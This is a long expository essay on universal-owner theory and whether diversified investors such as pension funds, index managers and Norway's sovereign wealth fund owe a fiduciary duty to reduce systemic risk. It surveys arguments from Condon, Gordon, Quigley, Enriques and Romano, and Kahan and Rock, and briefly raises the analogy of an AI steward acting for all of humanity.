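# Universal-owner theory and a fiduciary duty to reduce systemic risk

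## Universal owners, systemic risk and what a fiduciary owes

Universal-owner theory concerns investors whose holdings are so broad that they resemble the whole economy. Its proponents argue that such an investor bears part of the damage any one company does to others, and so has a financial reason to act against risks to the economy at large. Many of these investors are fiduciaries, legally bound to use the power entrusted to them for someone else's benefit. If the theory is right, their duty to the people whose money they hold may include working to reduce economy-wide risk.

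Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is a clear example of the problem. The Norwegian state pays its oil and gas revenues into the fund, and Norges Bank Investment Management, an arm of the central bank, runs it. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investment areas*, the fund holds shares in about 7,200 companies and owns on average 1.5 percent of all listed companies. Its stakes in very large companies are similar in size. In mid-2026, it held 1.28 percent of Nvidia, 1.24 percent of Apple and 1.27 percent of Microsoft, according to The Business Times' *Norway wealth fund posts record US$184 billion profit in first half* (2026).

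Trouble at one company does little harm to a fund like this. If a carmaker has to recall a faulty model, the fund loses little, and rival carmakers in the same portfolio pick up some of the lost sales. But when a harm hits nearly every company at once, the fund can't escape it by swapping one share for another, and leaving the stock market altogether takes time and willing buyers. In Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), a letter to the finance ministry, the central bank warned that diversification gives no protection against upheavals that reach many markets and sectors together, and that the fund's size leaves very little room to sell quickly in a crisis. Otaviano Canuto, a former vice president of the World Bank, described the fund in Observer's *Norway Oil Fund CEO Nicolai Tangen Pushes Back on Tech Caps* (2026) as "diversified across the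 market, not away from it". Norges Bank estimated that a severe geopolitical rupture would cut the fund's value by 30 to 40 percent. Its estimate of the loss if artificial intelligence disappoints investors rose from 18 percent in the 2024 version of the exercise to 35 percent in the 2025 version. These figures come from stress tests of deliberately severe scenarios and don't indicate how likely those scenarios are.

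Norges Bank advised the ministry to accept the danger from the index's heavy weighting in a few technology companies as a feature of owning the market. Universal-owner theorists more ambitiously recommend tackling the source of a shared harm through investor stewardship, in which investors try to influence what companies do through voting, talks with companies and policy work.

### The terms

An asset owner is an institution that invests its own money, such as a pension fund, a university endowment or a sovereign wealth fund. An asset manager is a firm that asset owners and savers pay to invest and vote on their behalf. BlackRock and Vanguard are the best-known examples. Much of what these firms sell is index funds. An index fund's manager buys all the securities in a market index, or a representative sample of them, so that the fund's value tracks the index, according to the Investment Company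 Institute's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* (2026). A saver with a few thousand dollars in a world index fund therefore has the same kind of exposure as the Norwegian fund, on a much smaller scale, but no influence over the companies.

An externality is a cost or benefit that a company's activity puts on others and that its accounts leave out. *Pension Funds as Universal Owners* (Urwin, 2011) works through the example of the 2010 blow-out of a BP oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. The spill damaged the property and livelihoods of many people who had no dealings with BP. BP bore part of the cost through litigation, compensation and new regulation, and at the worst point the market estimated the bill at about half of BP's value. An investor who held only BP shares had reason to care about the part of the damage BP would have to pay for, but one who also held the hotels, insurers and seafood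 companies along the coast had reason to care about much of the rest.

Systematic risk and systemic risk are also easy to confuse. Systematic risk moves the whole market, so diversification does not remove it. Systemic risk is the risk that failure in one part of a system spreads and damages the whole. If a central bank raises interest rates sharply, almost all shares fall together even though nothing in the system has failed, so the risk is systematic. If a large payments company collapses, shops cannot take money, their suppliers go unpaid, and the banks that lent to those suppliers stop lending to anyone. That failure is systemic, and it also becomes a systematic loss if it spreads far enough to pull down the whole market.

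Writers on universal ownership, including Gosling (2024) in *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, often use "systemic" and "systematic" interchangeably because the dangers that interest them, such as climate change, tend to be both. The distinction still matters for the argument because a portfolio reflects only losses that affect the prices of its holdings. A chain of failures that ruins a region without affecting the market is fully systemic, but a universal owner may have no financial reason to prevent it.

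### Loyalty, care and impartiality

The core of fiduciary duty is simple in theory: the client's best interests come first (de Oliveira, De La Cruz and Tank, *Institutional Investor Engagement and Stewardship*, 2026). Lawyers divide this into several duties, three of which bear on large investors.

The duty of loyalty requires trustees to act for the beneficiaries, not for themselves or third parties. For example, the mayor of a city in financial trouble might press the trustees of the municipal workers' pension fund to buy the city's bonds at a poor price. Trustees who bought the bonds for the city's sake would breach the duty, even if the purchase spared the city a crisis, because the money is held to pay members' pensions.

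The duty of care, which trust lawyers call prudence, requires a fiduciary to act with the skill and caution of a prudent person in that role. Trustees would breach it if they put a tenth of the fund into a private loan scheme because a neighbouring fund had done so, without reading the terms or taking advice. Whether trustees have met the duty depends on their conduct when they made the decision, not on whether the investment later made a profit or a loss.

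The duty of impartiality, which requires a fiduciary to weigh fairly the interests of different beneficiaries, receives less attention in writing about stewardship but may matter most for slow-moving dangers. A pension fund owes money to an 80-year-old who draws her pension now and to a 25-year-old who will start drawing his in the 2060s. A policy that raises dividends this decade but leaves companies weaker in thirty years favours her at his expense, while one that demands heavy sacrifice now for safety later favours him at hers. Urwin ties universal ownership to preserving equity between generations whose claims on a fund may compete. However, the duty does not require a fund to put younger beneficiaries first.

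What a fiduciary owes depends on who the beneficiaries are. A pension fund's beneficiaries are its working and retired members. Index-fund managers act for the savers who buy the funds, and the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association, puts the number of retail investors in registered funds in the United States at nearly 130 million. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026) names the Norwegian people as the fund's owners and says its managers safeguard it for future generations. These groups are large, and some include people not yet born, but none includes all of humanity. A farmer abroad whose water a portfolio company has poisoned may have a moral or tort claim, but the fund's trustees owe her no fiduciary duty.

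"Best interests" has usually meant financial interests. Norway's managers must seek the highest possible return after costs at an acceptable risk, and they pursue responsible investment within that objective. De Oliveira and colleagues, who work on corporate governance at the OECD, state as a general rule that institutional investors cannot pursue sustainability goals at the expense of returns unless clients have clearly told them to. They add that courts and regulators rarely second-guess an investor's decision unless they find clear neglect or a conflict of interest. Fiduciaries thus have considerable freedom to judge how to serve the financial interest, but much less to replace it with another aim.

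Universal-owner theory keeps the financial meaning of best interests but has the fiduciary assess gains and losses across the portfolio rather than at a single company. Gosling says it is now well established, including in case law, that fiduciary duty applies to the portfolio, but that the standing of efforts to manage systemic risk is less settled. He also distinguishes the theory from a related view, revived by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, that investors should serve everything shareholders care about, including their moral preferences. A universal owner in the strict sense may press an oil company to cut emissions only because the rest of the portfolio stands to gain more than the oil company loses.

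### How the idea developed

Writers usually credit the idea to Robert Monks and Nell Minow, American specialists in corporate governance who wrote about it in the mid-1990s. They had pension funds in mind, and Phenomenal World (2021) quotes their view that something good for pensioners but bad for society at large was virtually inconceivable. That view is too strong, because a pension fund can profit from a monopoly that overcharges people who have no pension, and the fund's broad holdings don't guarantee that its losses elsewhere will cancel the gain. The claim does show why people were drawn to the theory, which seemed to reconcile profit with the public good without anybody having to give up profit.

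James Hawley and Andrew Williams turned the remark into a theory. In a 2000 article, which Gosling quotes, they described an investor that in effect owns the economy and so "bears the costs of any shortfall in economic efficiency" and collects the rewards of any improvement. Their book of the same year, *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism*, supplied the history. According to *Universal Ownership*, a guide from the newsletter Universal Asset Owners, the book showed that ownership of corporate America had quietly become concentrated in pension funds, mutual funds and insurers, and argued that fiduciary duty ought to adapt. Two decades later Hawley and Jon Lukomnik named the practical programme "beta activism", after the finance term for how strongly a share moves with the market. Gosling objects that the phrase makes little sense, because the market's beta is 1 by definition and no activism can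 alter it. An investor could in principle lower the riskiness of the market as a whole, or the extra return that investors demand for bearing it.

Urwin, then at the consultancy Towers Watson, wrote for the people who run pension funds. He insisted that the motive is purely financial and that benefits to society are a by-product, which made the approach easier to reconcile with fiduciary duty. He also noted that the term "universal owner" is ambiguous. It could mean any large, long-term and widely diversified investor, and he counted about 300 of these, each with assets above roughly $10 billion. He preferred a narrower definition, met by only a handful of funds, under which a universal owner must also recognise its situation and act on it. That definition suits a call for leadership, but if universal owners are by definition those who act on shared risks, nobody can ask whether a universal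 owner that doesn't act has failed its beneficiaries. The question can still be asked under the wider definition, which covers any long-term investor so large and diversified that its holdings resemble the whole economy.

The most important later refinement narrows who counts as a universal owner. In *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene*, Quigley (2019, revised March 2026) reserves the term for asset owners such as pension funds, endowments and sovereign wealth funds. She proposes calling the large, diversified and mainly index-tracking firms that invest on their behalf "universal managers". Other writers don't make this distinction. *Will Systematic Stewardship Save the Planet* applies "universal owners" to the big asset managers, and the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Universal Owners* lists mutual funds beside pension funds.

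A hypothetical example with realistic numbers shows why Quigley distinguishes universal owners from asset managers. Suppose a pension fund places $100 billion with a manager that charges 0.05 percent a year, or $50 million. A shared harm that takes 1 percent off the market costs the fund $1 billion but cuts the manager's yearly fee by only $500,000, and the manager must pay for any work to prevent the harm out of that fee. Quigley goes further, arguing that managers' incentives run counter to addressing climate change and other catastrophic risks, so that universal owners end up financing conduct that hurts them. The example shows only that managers have little to gain from preventing such harm. For their incentives to run in the opposite direction, they would need another motive, such as winning business from the companies they might otherwise challenge.

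### Who holds the market now

The OECD (2025) reports in its *Corporate Governance Factbook* that institutions own nearly half of all listed equity worldwide, in a market of 44,000 companies worth $125 trillion. The share is higher in the countries where universal-owner theory developed. De Oliveira and colleagues find that asset managers held 65 percent of listed equity in the United States in 2024 and 59 percent in the United Kingdom.

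Index funds account for less of this than their fame suggests. The Investment Company Institute calculates that index funds focused on American shares held 19 percent of the US stock market at the end of 2025, up from 11 percent ten years before, and that all US-registered funds together held 33 percent. The institute calls the index funds "relatively small investors". But its count covers only registered funds and puts pension funds among the "other investors", so it would exclude an index portfolio that a manager runs directly for a pension fund. That probably explains much of the gap between the institute's 33 percent and the OECD figure of 65 percent. Index funds' share is still growing. The Investment Company Institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026) reports that they hold 63.8 percent of the money in American funds that buy domestic shares.

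Voting power has become more concentrated than ownership of the money invested. Funds normally leave voting to their managers, and the five largest fund companies managed 58 percent of US mutual-fund and exchange-traded-fund assets at the end of 2025, up from 35 percent in 2005. Most people exposed to the whole market therefore rely on a universal manager, in Quigley's sense, to vote for them.

Norway's fund is the clearest example of a universal owner because it combines features that other investors have only separately. It was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, more than $2 trillion, has no short-term liabilities that could force it to sell, and votes at the shareholder meetings of the companies it owns. In Norges Bank Investment Management's *Press conference 12 August* (2026), its managers argue, much as Hawley and Williams did, that the fund's future value depends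 on sustainable growth and well-functioning markets, and that owning a small share of most of the world's largest companies gives it some ability to influence them. Still, the fund only loosely resembles "the whole economy". More than half of it is invested in the United States, nearly three quarters of it was in shares in mid-2026, and small family firms, unpaid work and public services hardly figure in it.

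Advanced AI could put another kind of body, an AI steward, in a comparable position. An AI steward controls advanced AI and claims, or is given, the task of using it for all humanity. Everyone would be its beneficiary, and it would have to weigh catastrophic AI risk, which is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control.

Do investors who hold shares across the whole market owe their beneficiaries a duty to reduce systemic risk, or does the law only permit them to try? If they do owe this duty, would an AI steward owe the same duty to humanity, even though it has no portfolio that would lose value from the harm?

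## The case that owners of the whole market should act

Proponents of universal ownership give three reasons for acting on shared risks. First, an investor that owns the whole market receives part of the benefit when it prevents harm. Second, it can reduce risk that diversification leaves in place. Third, it cannot escape a rare collapse that would damage everything it holds. These reasons rest on different premises, so a trustee could accept one and reject the others.

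### Harm that comes back to the owner

Hawley and Williams began by observing that a cost one company pushes onto others stays in a universal owner's portfolio. Economists say that a decision-maker internalises an externality when it bears the cost its decision imposes on others. In *Externalities and the Common Owner*, the American legal scholar Madison Condon (2021) argues that a diversified owner gains from curbing a harm if the owner's share of the cost to the company that acts is smaller than its share of the benefit to the rest of the portfolio.

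Suppose a fund owns 1 percent of every company. Cleaning up a chemical plant would cost the company that runs it $10 billion and save other companies $15 billion in losses. The fund would lose $100 million on the chemical company and gain $150 million on the others, so it would end up $50 million better off. An investor who owns 1 percent of the chemical company and nothing else would lose $100 million. If both investors care only about money, the fund should vote for the cleanup and the other investor should vote against it.

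Suppose a fund owns a fraction *a* of the company that acts and a fraction *r* of the others, and the measure costs the company *C* and saves the others *B*. The fund gains when *r* × *B* is greater than *a* × *C*. If it owns the same fraction of every company, it gains whenever *B* is greater than *C*. A fund with 0.01 percent of every company therefore favours the same measures as a fund with 5 percent, but the smaller fund would gain only $500,000 from the clean-up, which may not pay for a campaign.

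The answer changes if a fund's holdings are uneven. A fund that owned 2 percent of the chemical company and 1 percent of the others would lose $200 million and gain $150 million. It would oppose the clean-up even though companies as a whole would gain on net.

The same arithmetic applies to benefits that a company can't keep for itself. An engineering firm that trains apprentices may lose them to a competitor, so its shareholders have a reason to cut the training. A fund that owns both firms keeps the benefit. Monks and Minow, quoted in Gordon's *Systematic Stewardship* (2022), argued that pension funds could take an interest in vocational education, retraining and pollution. They thought an investor focused on one company or industry would reject such spending because it made the company less competitive.

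Condon developed her argument to explain why large diversified investors had begun to press oil companies to cut emissions. This was puzzling because standard theory predicted that shareholders would want as much profit as possible from each company, and that diversified shareholders would pay little attention to any one of them. She found the investors' stated reasons unconvincing. The investors said, for example, that undisclosed lobbying put a company's reputation at risk, but disclosing it was what would expose the company to public criticism. Index funds were among the most vocal in asking for information about climate risk, although they can't sell a share when they learn that it is overpriced. Shareholders with concentrated stakes also supported climate resolutions less than the institutions did, which is odd if the resolutions were good for the company.

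This evidence is consistent with a portfolio motive but does not prove one. Asset managers may also want to please clients who care about the climate, and concentrated owners may side with management for other reasons.

The condition excludes losses outside the portfolio. If the clean-up saved other listed companies only $8 billion but spared fishing villages $20 billion, the fund would lose $20 million by supporting it. The clean-up must also reduce pollution overall. If a competitor takes over the chemical company's production and pollutes just as much, the clean-up still costs money but no longer brings the benefit. Whether an actual harm meets the condition depends on estimates, such as the one Condon made for two oil companies.

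### Lowering the risk of the whole market

Gordon, who teaches corporate law at Columbia University, makes a different argument, which he calls systematic stewardship. He starts from modern portfolio theory, which Harry Markowitz founded in 1952 and the asset management industry relies on. In that theory, investors care about risk as well as return. They can diversify away company-specific risk, so they earn no extra return for bearing it. Gordon argues that stewardship should focus on the risk that remains, which moves the whole market.

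Investors can gain even if companies earn less. Suppose investors expect shares to return 5 percentage points a year more than government bills. The standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary from year to year, is 16 points. The extra return per unit of risk is 5 divided by 16, or 0.31. Now suppose stewardship makes the economy steadier but lowers profits somewhat, so that the expected extra return falls to 4.8 points and the standard deviation to 15. The ratio rises to 0.32. An investor comfortable with the old level of risk could move money from bills into shares until the standard deviation was back at 16, and would then expect an extra 5.12 points instead of 5.

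Gordon notes that Condon's oil example shows higher expected returns, not lower systematic risk. The two arguments can lead to opposite votes. Suppose an activist investor wants a large bank to take more risk. The strategy would add $30 billion to the bank's expected value. It would also create an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of a crisis that costs other companies $25 trillion. The expected loss to those companies is $25 billion, so a fund that owns 1 percent of every company would expect a net gain of $50 million. On Condon's condition, it should back the activist. But the fund would also face an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $250 billion, and an investor who worries about large losses could reasonably refuse. Gordon's examples of systematic stewardship include a vote for a bank's cautious managers against such an activist.

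Financial stability is the clearest of the three risks he proposes as targets. Between October 2007 and March 2009, the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost 57 percent. Stock market losses came to nearly $8 trillion, and American output fell 4.3 percent. Doubts about which banks were solvent led even sound banks to hold back loans, which hurt companies that had nothing to do with the original bad bets. The failure of a single bank, such as Lehman Brothers, can do this kind of damage, so a fund has a reason to look closely at individual banks.

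Climate change is the second risk on Gordon's list. No single company can cause or prevent it, so he relies on managers across an industry watching how shareholders vote at one company and adjusting their own plans. He cites an estimate by Solomon Hsiang and colleagues that each degree of warming would cost 1.2 percent of GDP. Four degrees would therefore cost slightly more than the drop in GDP during the financial crisis. But a loss that builds up predictably over decades mostly lowers expected returns, so it fits Condon's argument better. Gordon's better reason for calling climate change a risk is that ocean currents and ice sheets may change abruptly, at a time nobody can predict.

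He proposes social stability more tentatively as a reason for funds to act. Diversified investors lose little when one company fails, so they want each company to specialise and take profitable risks. Executives receive shares for accepting this risk, while employees usually receive nothing for it and lose their jobs when the business shrinks. If enough people resent this, a political backlash could reduce profits across the market, so a fund might support managers who resist layoffs. This is the weakest of his three cases, because a fund that fears a backlash could also lobby against the laws that angry voters want, which might protect its portfolio without helping employees.

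The list excludes some things that are good for the whole economy, such as education and infrastructure. These probably raise returns across the portfolio, but governments make most of the decisions about them, and Gordon doubts that fund managers are well placed to judge them.

Gordon thinks the approach suits index funds because other forms of stewardship don't. If Burger King improves its restaurants, it will mostly take customers from McDonald's, which the fund also owns. An index fund charges very low fees and buys shares without researching the companies, so it has little money or knowledge with which to advise any of them. A policy that applies to thousands of companies costs much less than advising them individually. Gordon wants funds to press for standard disclosure of climate and financial risks, so that markets can price them. For the most part, funds would then vote on proposals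 from specialist investors and campaign groups instead of starting their own campaigns, a strategy he calls "leading from behind". They would have to do more of the work themselves at banks, because the activists who target banks tend to want them to take more risk.

Managers' incentives are a harder problem. Gordon argues that managers gain from a safer market because their fees rise and fall with the value of the assets they manage. But he concedes that preventing a loss does not visibly increase assets, so managers may do too little. This concession is persuasive because only a small fraction of any market-wide loss reaches a manager through its fees. He hopes that stewardship codes, and managers' wish to be seen as using their power responsibly, will lead them to do more.

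Gordon is also wary of the larger hopes people have placed in universal owners. A fund's investors have interests besides their portfolios. Share ownership is concentrated among the wealthy, much of the economy is privately held, and governments will not surrender power to asset managers. He bases his theory on the diversified fund, whatever the size of the firm that runs it.

### Rare and extreme losses

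Quigley adds a catastrophic-risk argument to universal-owner theory. She starts from the point that diversified asset owners have always earned most of their returns from the overall performance of the market. Index funds do so by design, since they don't pick shares. In *Moving Beyond Modern Portfolio Theory*, Lukomnik and Hawley argue that investors should therefore try to reduce market-wide risk, which finance scholars treat as something given from outside.

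The importance of the market's performance shows how much an investor has at stake, but that lesson also depends on a second premise, that spending money to improve the market's performance would make enough difference to justify the expense.

Ordinary measures of risk understate the threat from extreme events. Many financial models assume that market returns follow a bell curve. In a market with an average return of 7 percent and a standard deviation of 16 percent, a bell curve implies a loss of half or more in a single year only about once in 5,000 years. American shares lost more than half their value in the seventeen months after October 2007. A distribution has fat tails when extreme outcomes are much more common than a bell curve implies. Quigley wants universal owners to pay attention to the risk that such outcomes pose to their portfolios.

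A collapse also does damage that doesn't show in an average year's figures. A fund that loses half its value must double what remains to recover. A pension fund must keep paying pensions in the meantime, and may have to sell shares at the bottom of the market to do so. Insurance may not help if the same event ruins the insurer.

Suppose there is a 1-in-200 chance each year of an event that would destroy 60 percent of the market's value. The expected loss is 0.3 percent of the portfolio a year, or $300 million for a fund of $100 billion. Halving the risk would be worth $150 million a year to the fund, even though nobody would see the benefit in almost any year.

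The threat may also lower share prices before any disaster happens. Gordon cites research by Robert Barro and others on whether fear of rare disasters helps to explain why shares have returned so much more than US Treasury bills. Economists still disagree about how much of the gap this fear explains. If investors demand a higher return because they fear a collapse, they pay less for shares today, and making a collapse less likely would raise prices at once. Older members of a pension fund would gain more from this because they already own their shares. Younger members have yet to buy most of theirs and would pay the higher prices, though for a safer investment.

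The main difficulty is that nobody can measure these probabilities well. If the true chance is 1 in 2,000, halving it is worth $15 million a year to the same fund, not $150 million. A trustee may have little evidence for choosing between the two figures, and the choice could determine whether a campaign is worth its cost.

### Companies that can harm the whole system

Caring about the whole portfolio can also lead an owner to do harm. Imagine that one investor owns every bakery in a city. A price cut would earn one bakery an extra $10,000 and cost the others $15,000 in lost sales. The investor would stop it because the one bakery's gain is smaller than the others' loss, just as the fund with 1 percent of everything would stop the chemical company's pollution. But the price cut would have helped the bakeries' customers, whose savings don't appear in the investor's accounts.

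Enriques and Romano (2022) use a similar bakery example in *Rewiring Corporate Law for an Interconnected World* to argue for a narrower role for diversified owners. They point out that such owners and single-company shareholders agree most of the time. Both groups dislike a takeover that serves only the chief executive's vanity and like a merger that makes the companies involved more valuable. The two groups disagree when a strategy helps the company at the expense of the portfolio, or the reverse.

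For most companies, Enriques and Romano want the law to favour shareholders who try to increase the value of the individual company. Competition then pushes each company to make things that people want, using knowledge of its customers that an owner of thousands of companies lacks. Regulation and lawsuits can correct some of the harm that companies do to others, but some will remain. This view depends on an assumption, which they trace to the economist Robert Lucas, that shocks to individual companies average out and have little effect on the wider economy.

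They argue that the assumption fails for a limited group of "central" companies, and that the law should give diversified shareholders relatively more say in them. Some are financial institutions whose failure would threaten the system, and international regulators already publish a list of these every year. Others occupy important places in supply networks. Xavier Gabaix found that shocks to the 100 largest American companies explained about a third of the fluctuations in US output. During the 2008 crisis, Ford's chief executive asked Congress to help his competitors. The carmakers shared more than 90 percent of their suppliers, and he warned that a competitor's bankruptcy could disrupt Ford's production within days or even hours. The largest polluters also count as central. Richard Heede calculated that twenty companies have accounted for 30 percent of the world's energy-related emissions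 of carbon dioxide and methane.

Enriques and Romano take no position on whether large investors have too much power overall. A lawmaker who wants to restrain these investors could still follow the proposal by restraining them less at central companies than at others. Enriques and Romano also do not expect investors to replace governments. Diversified investors have some reason to care about cross-border damage that national politicians may neglect, but they may themselves neglect consumers and unlisted businesses, which governments can protect.

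The proposal removes much, but not all, of the danger in the bakery example, because large banks also compete with one another, as do oil producers. Giving diversified owners more influence over these companies might reduce emissions or reckless lending, but it might also raise the price of loans and fuel. Lawmakers would still need competition law to separate wanted influence from unwanted influence. They would also have to identify central companies before a crisis, which is easier for a big polluter than for an obscure supplier that a whole industry depends on.

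### May, should and must

Writers on stewardship often fail to distinguish three conclusions of different strength. If fiduciaries *may* act against a shared risk, doing so does not betray their beneficiaries. If they *should* act, acting is the better choice once they have counted the costs. If they *must* act, a fiduciary who does nothing breaches a duty, and the beneficiaries have a valid complaint.

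The internalisation argument most directly supports the claim that trustees may act. A measure that meets Condon's condition raises the value of the whole portfolio, so trustees who support it are not sacrificing their members' money to benefit other people.

The case is simpler for a pension fund than for an asset manager. Condon notes that a pension fund pays all its members from one pool, so every member is equally diversified. An asset manager runs many funds and commonly votes all their shares the same way. An investor in the manager's energy fund may lose from a vote that helps everyone else, and the manager owes that investor a duty too.

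To argue that a fund should act, and not merely that it may, one must estimate what its own effort would achieve. The fund that owns 1 percent of everything would gain $50 million from the chemical clean-up. If a $2 million campaign raises the chance of a clean-up by 10 percentage points, the expected gain is $5 million and the fund should go ahead. If it raises the chance by only 3 points, the expected gain is $1.5 million and the campaign wastes members' money. The fund also has a reason to wait for another investor to pay for the campaign, since it would gain the same $50 million from a clean-up. Sharing the cost would make action worthwhile for more funds if enough of them joined.

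Gordon's case that funds should act is most convincing for voting, which costs much less than campaigning. A fund that is going to vote on a bank's strategy anyway can consider the danger to its other holdings at little extra cost. In places he goes further, calling systematic stewardship an obligation from the beneficiaries' point of view and saying that pension managers who ignore market-wide risk fall short of the goal of maximising risk-adjusted returns. Yet he also lets funds wait for others to make proposals, then judge each one for themselves. His argument therefore supports a duty to consider market-wide risk, but not a duty to reach a particular decision or start a campaign.

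The possibility of rare and extreme losses strengthens the case that owners should act, because the amounts at stake are so large. It does less to show that they must act, because careful trustees can disagree widely about the probabilities. Trustees would come closest to having a duty to act if the danger was well established and the fund had a cheap and effective way to reduce it, so that no prudent trustee would refuse. Enriques and Romano address lawmakers and don't argue for any duty on fiduciaries, but those conditions are most likely to be met at the companies they identify as central.

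Trustees ignore a financial danger to their members if they vote for a riskier strategy at a large bank without asking how the bank's failure would affect the rest of the fund. If they weigh the evidence on that risk and still vote for the strategy, they may be making a mistake, but none of these arguments shows that they have breached a duty.

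## The case that fiduciaries should keep to returns, company by company

On the single-firm view, directors, and the investors who vote for them, should try to increase the value of each company on its own. Its supporters may worry about climate change and bank failures as much as anyone, but they doubt that shareholders should be the ones to address these dangers, because shareholders' efforts would often fail and other people would bear much of the burden.

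Kahan and Rock (2023) make this argument most fully in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*. The two American law professors accept that large diversified investors have a stronger interest than a company's managers in limiting the harm that company does to others. They object to investors knowingly making one company less valuable in order to raise the value of the rest, which they call a tradeoff.

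### When rivals expand

Condon imagined BlackRock getting ExxonMobil and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40 percent. On her estimates, BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion on its shares in the two companies but avoid $9.7 billion of climate damage to its other holdings. Kahan and Rock calculate that BlackRock would lose money overall if rivals expanded production enough to cancel more than 35 percent of that benefit.

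How much rivals expand depends on how Exxon makes the cut. If it sells an oilfield, the buyer will probably pump about as much as Exxon would have, and a careless buyer may pollute more. If Exxon keeps the field and pumps less, other producers can fill the gap. Index funds can't direct state-owned companies such as Kuwait Petroleum, and some 9,000 independent producers account for 83 percent of American oil output. Other producers might not replace the whole cut, because some of them have higher costs than Exxon. Kahan and Rock cite an estimate that they replace about half. On Condon's figures, BlackRock would then avoid only $4.85 billion of damage and end up $1.45 billion worse off. But the estimate comes from research on American oil leasing, so it may not apply to Exxon. BlackRock would also recover part of its loss through its shares in the rivals that expanded.

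Some ways of cutting emissions don't help a company's competitors. If Exxon fitted energy-efficient windows in its offices, it might lose a little money, but no competitor could sell more oil as a result. Kahan and Rock also suppose that Exxon could cut emissions by 4 percent at no cost to itself by dropping barely profitable projects, and that this would save BlackRock's other holdings $970 million. BlackRock could press for that without forecasting what competitors would do. Kahan and Rock think investors have every reason to seek such changes, but expect the changes to remove only a small part of the harm.

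In his published reply, Gordon concedes that other producers could make up Exxon's lost output. He says a diversified investor might therefore decline to back directors who promised to cut production, unless it saw the campaign as a step towards government limits on all producers. On that view, the campaign's value depends on a law that may never pass.

His banking example is more convincing. If a giant bank gives up a risky business, smaller lenders may take it over, but the failure of one small lender would do much less damage. The danger would return only if many of them took the same risks and failed together.

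### The shareholders who own little else

A company's shareholders have different savings, jobs and plans, but they all have an interest in the value of that company. Their interests diverge once directors consider shareholders' other holdings. In March 2021, Exxon made up about 0.59 percent of the value of the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. By Kahan and Rock's figures, it made up 0.11 percent of the reported holdings of the asset manager T. Rowe Price and 3.85 percent of those of another manager, First Eagle. A production cut that suited an index fund could therefore hurt First Eagle. It would be worse for a retired engineer with all his savings in Exxon shares, who would bear the loss and receive none of the gain.

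Corporate law avoids this conflict by having directors disregard what their shareholders own elsewhere. Directors owe their duties to their own company and must run it for all its shareholders, including those with little power. Kahan and Rock add that a duty to consider employees and suppliers would not help universal owners. Exxon's workers, for example, would lose jobs if production fell, and few own enough shares in other companies to gain from the drop.

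Kahan and Rock use a hypothetical case to show how the law would treat an open tradeoff. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index managers, work together to elect directors who have promised to make Condon's cut. The share price falls by 20 percent, and other shareholders sue. The directors have nearly admitted disloyalty, because they harmed the company to benefit some of its owners. A court might also find that the three managers jointly controlled the company and therefore owed duties to the other shareholders.

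The managers could protect themselves by acting separately, leaving others to nominate directors, and defending the cut as good for Exxon, but each precaution would make a deep cut less likely. When Kahan and Rock wrote, they could not identify any campaign that had proposed such a tradeoff.

As Condon recognised, an asset manager would also have to answer to clients in its other funds. BlackRock's American energy fund had 39 percent of its money in Exxon and Chevron, so its investors would lose nearly 8 percent if both stocks fell 20 percent. Pension funds can face the same conflict, since large ones often keep separate pools for different groups, as Kahan and Rock note.

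### Gordon's reply

Gordon answers that investors already press companies to follow rules that are good for the portfolio but bad for some of the companies in it. His main example is the staggered board, on which only some of the directors face election each year. Large investors oppose staggered boards almost everywhere and threaten to vote against directors who keep them. Yet evidence from Massachusetts, which required such boards by law, suggests that some companies do better with them. Investors apply one rule to all companies because it is cheaper. Gordon observed in his original article that no one seemed to think shareholders could be sued over it.

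Diversified investors also encourage companies to borrow and pay out cash, which makes bankruptcy more likely and can ruin a shareholder with everything in one company. Kahan and Rock themselves acknowledge that shareholders' interests can also conflict in mergers. When Hewlett-Packard and Compaq agreed to merge, Walter Hewlett opposed the deal partly because he thought the terms were unfair to Hewlett-Packard's shareholders. An index fund with equal stakes in both companies had no reason to care how they divided the gains, and such investors' support for the merger helped defeat him.

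These examples show that shareholders may vote with their whole portfolio in mind, which Kahan and Rock largely accept. They are weaker evidence that directors may knowingly sacrifice their company. A fund that opposes staggered boards expects the average company to gain and doesn't know which ones will lose, whereas in Condon's example everyone knows from the start that Exxon and Chevron will lose.

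Gordon tries to close this gap with cases about controlling shareholders. In one, the oil company Sinclair had a subsidiary pay out large dividends, then spent its share of the money on exploration that the subsidiary could have done itself. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed it. Gordon asks why a board that may accommodate a controlling owner may not also accommodate a diversified majority. Anyone who buys shares in a large company today knows that diversified investors own most of it. But Sinclair's subsidiary paid its outside shareholders the same dividend per share, whereas Exxon's undiversified shareholders would receive nothing in return for their loss.

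Gordon is more persuasive about harm to outsiders. Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales studied documents from lawsuits over DuPont's production of Teflon. They found that the company chose a cheap, polluting process even though it knew of the damage to local people's health and could have prevented it for much less than the damage cost. The choice probably maximised expected profit, because DuPont was unlikely to be caught and lose in court. Gordon argues that corporate law doesn't oblige directors to make such a choice, and that shareholders can't be liable for insisting on a cleaner process.

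Kahan and Rock would probably agree about most cases like DuPont's, since they say directors have wide latitude to reduce harm if they can link the decision to the company's long-term success. The hard case is a board that admits to acting for its shareholders' other investments. Gordon would allow this at a bank like Lehman Brothers. He thinks it would be strange if shareholders had no legitimate part in restraining such a bank and had to leave that to the Federal Reserve.

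### Benefits to people outside the fund

Trust law supplies a separate argument about what trustees may do with their votes. In *Reconciling Fiduciary Duty and Social Conscience* (2020), Schanzenbach and Sitkoff examine when American trustees may use environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors. They derive two conditions from the sole interest rule, a strict form of the duty of loyalty. The trustee must reasonably conclude that using these factors will improve the beneficiary's return for the risk taken, and obtaining that benefit must be the trustee's only motive.

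The article draws on consulting work for Federated Investors, an asset manager that later became Federated Hermes. In a letter to the American securities regulator, Federated Hermes (2020) drew the same distinction between "risk-return ESG", which aims to improve the investor's own results, and "collateral benefits ESG", which aims at least partly to help someone else. The company had a commercial interest in a clear rule, but the conditions follow closely from the ordinary duty of loyalty.

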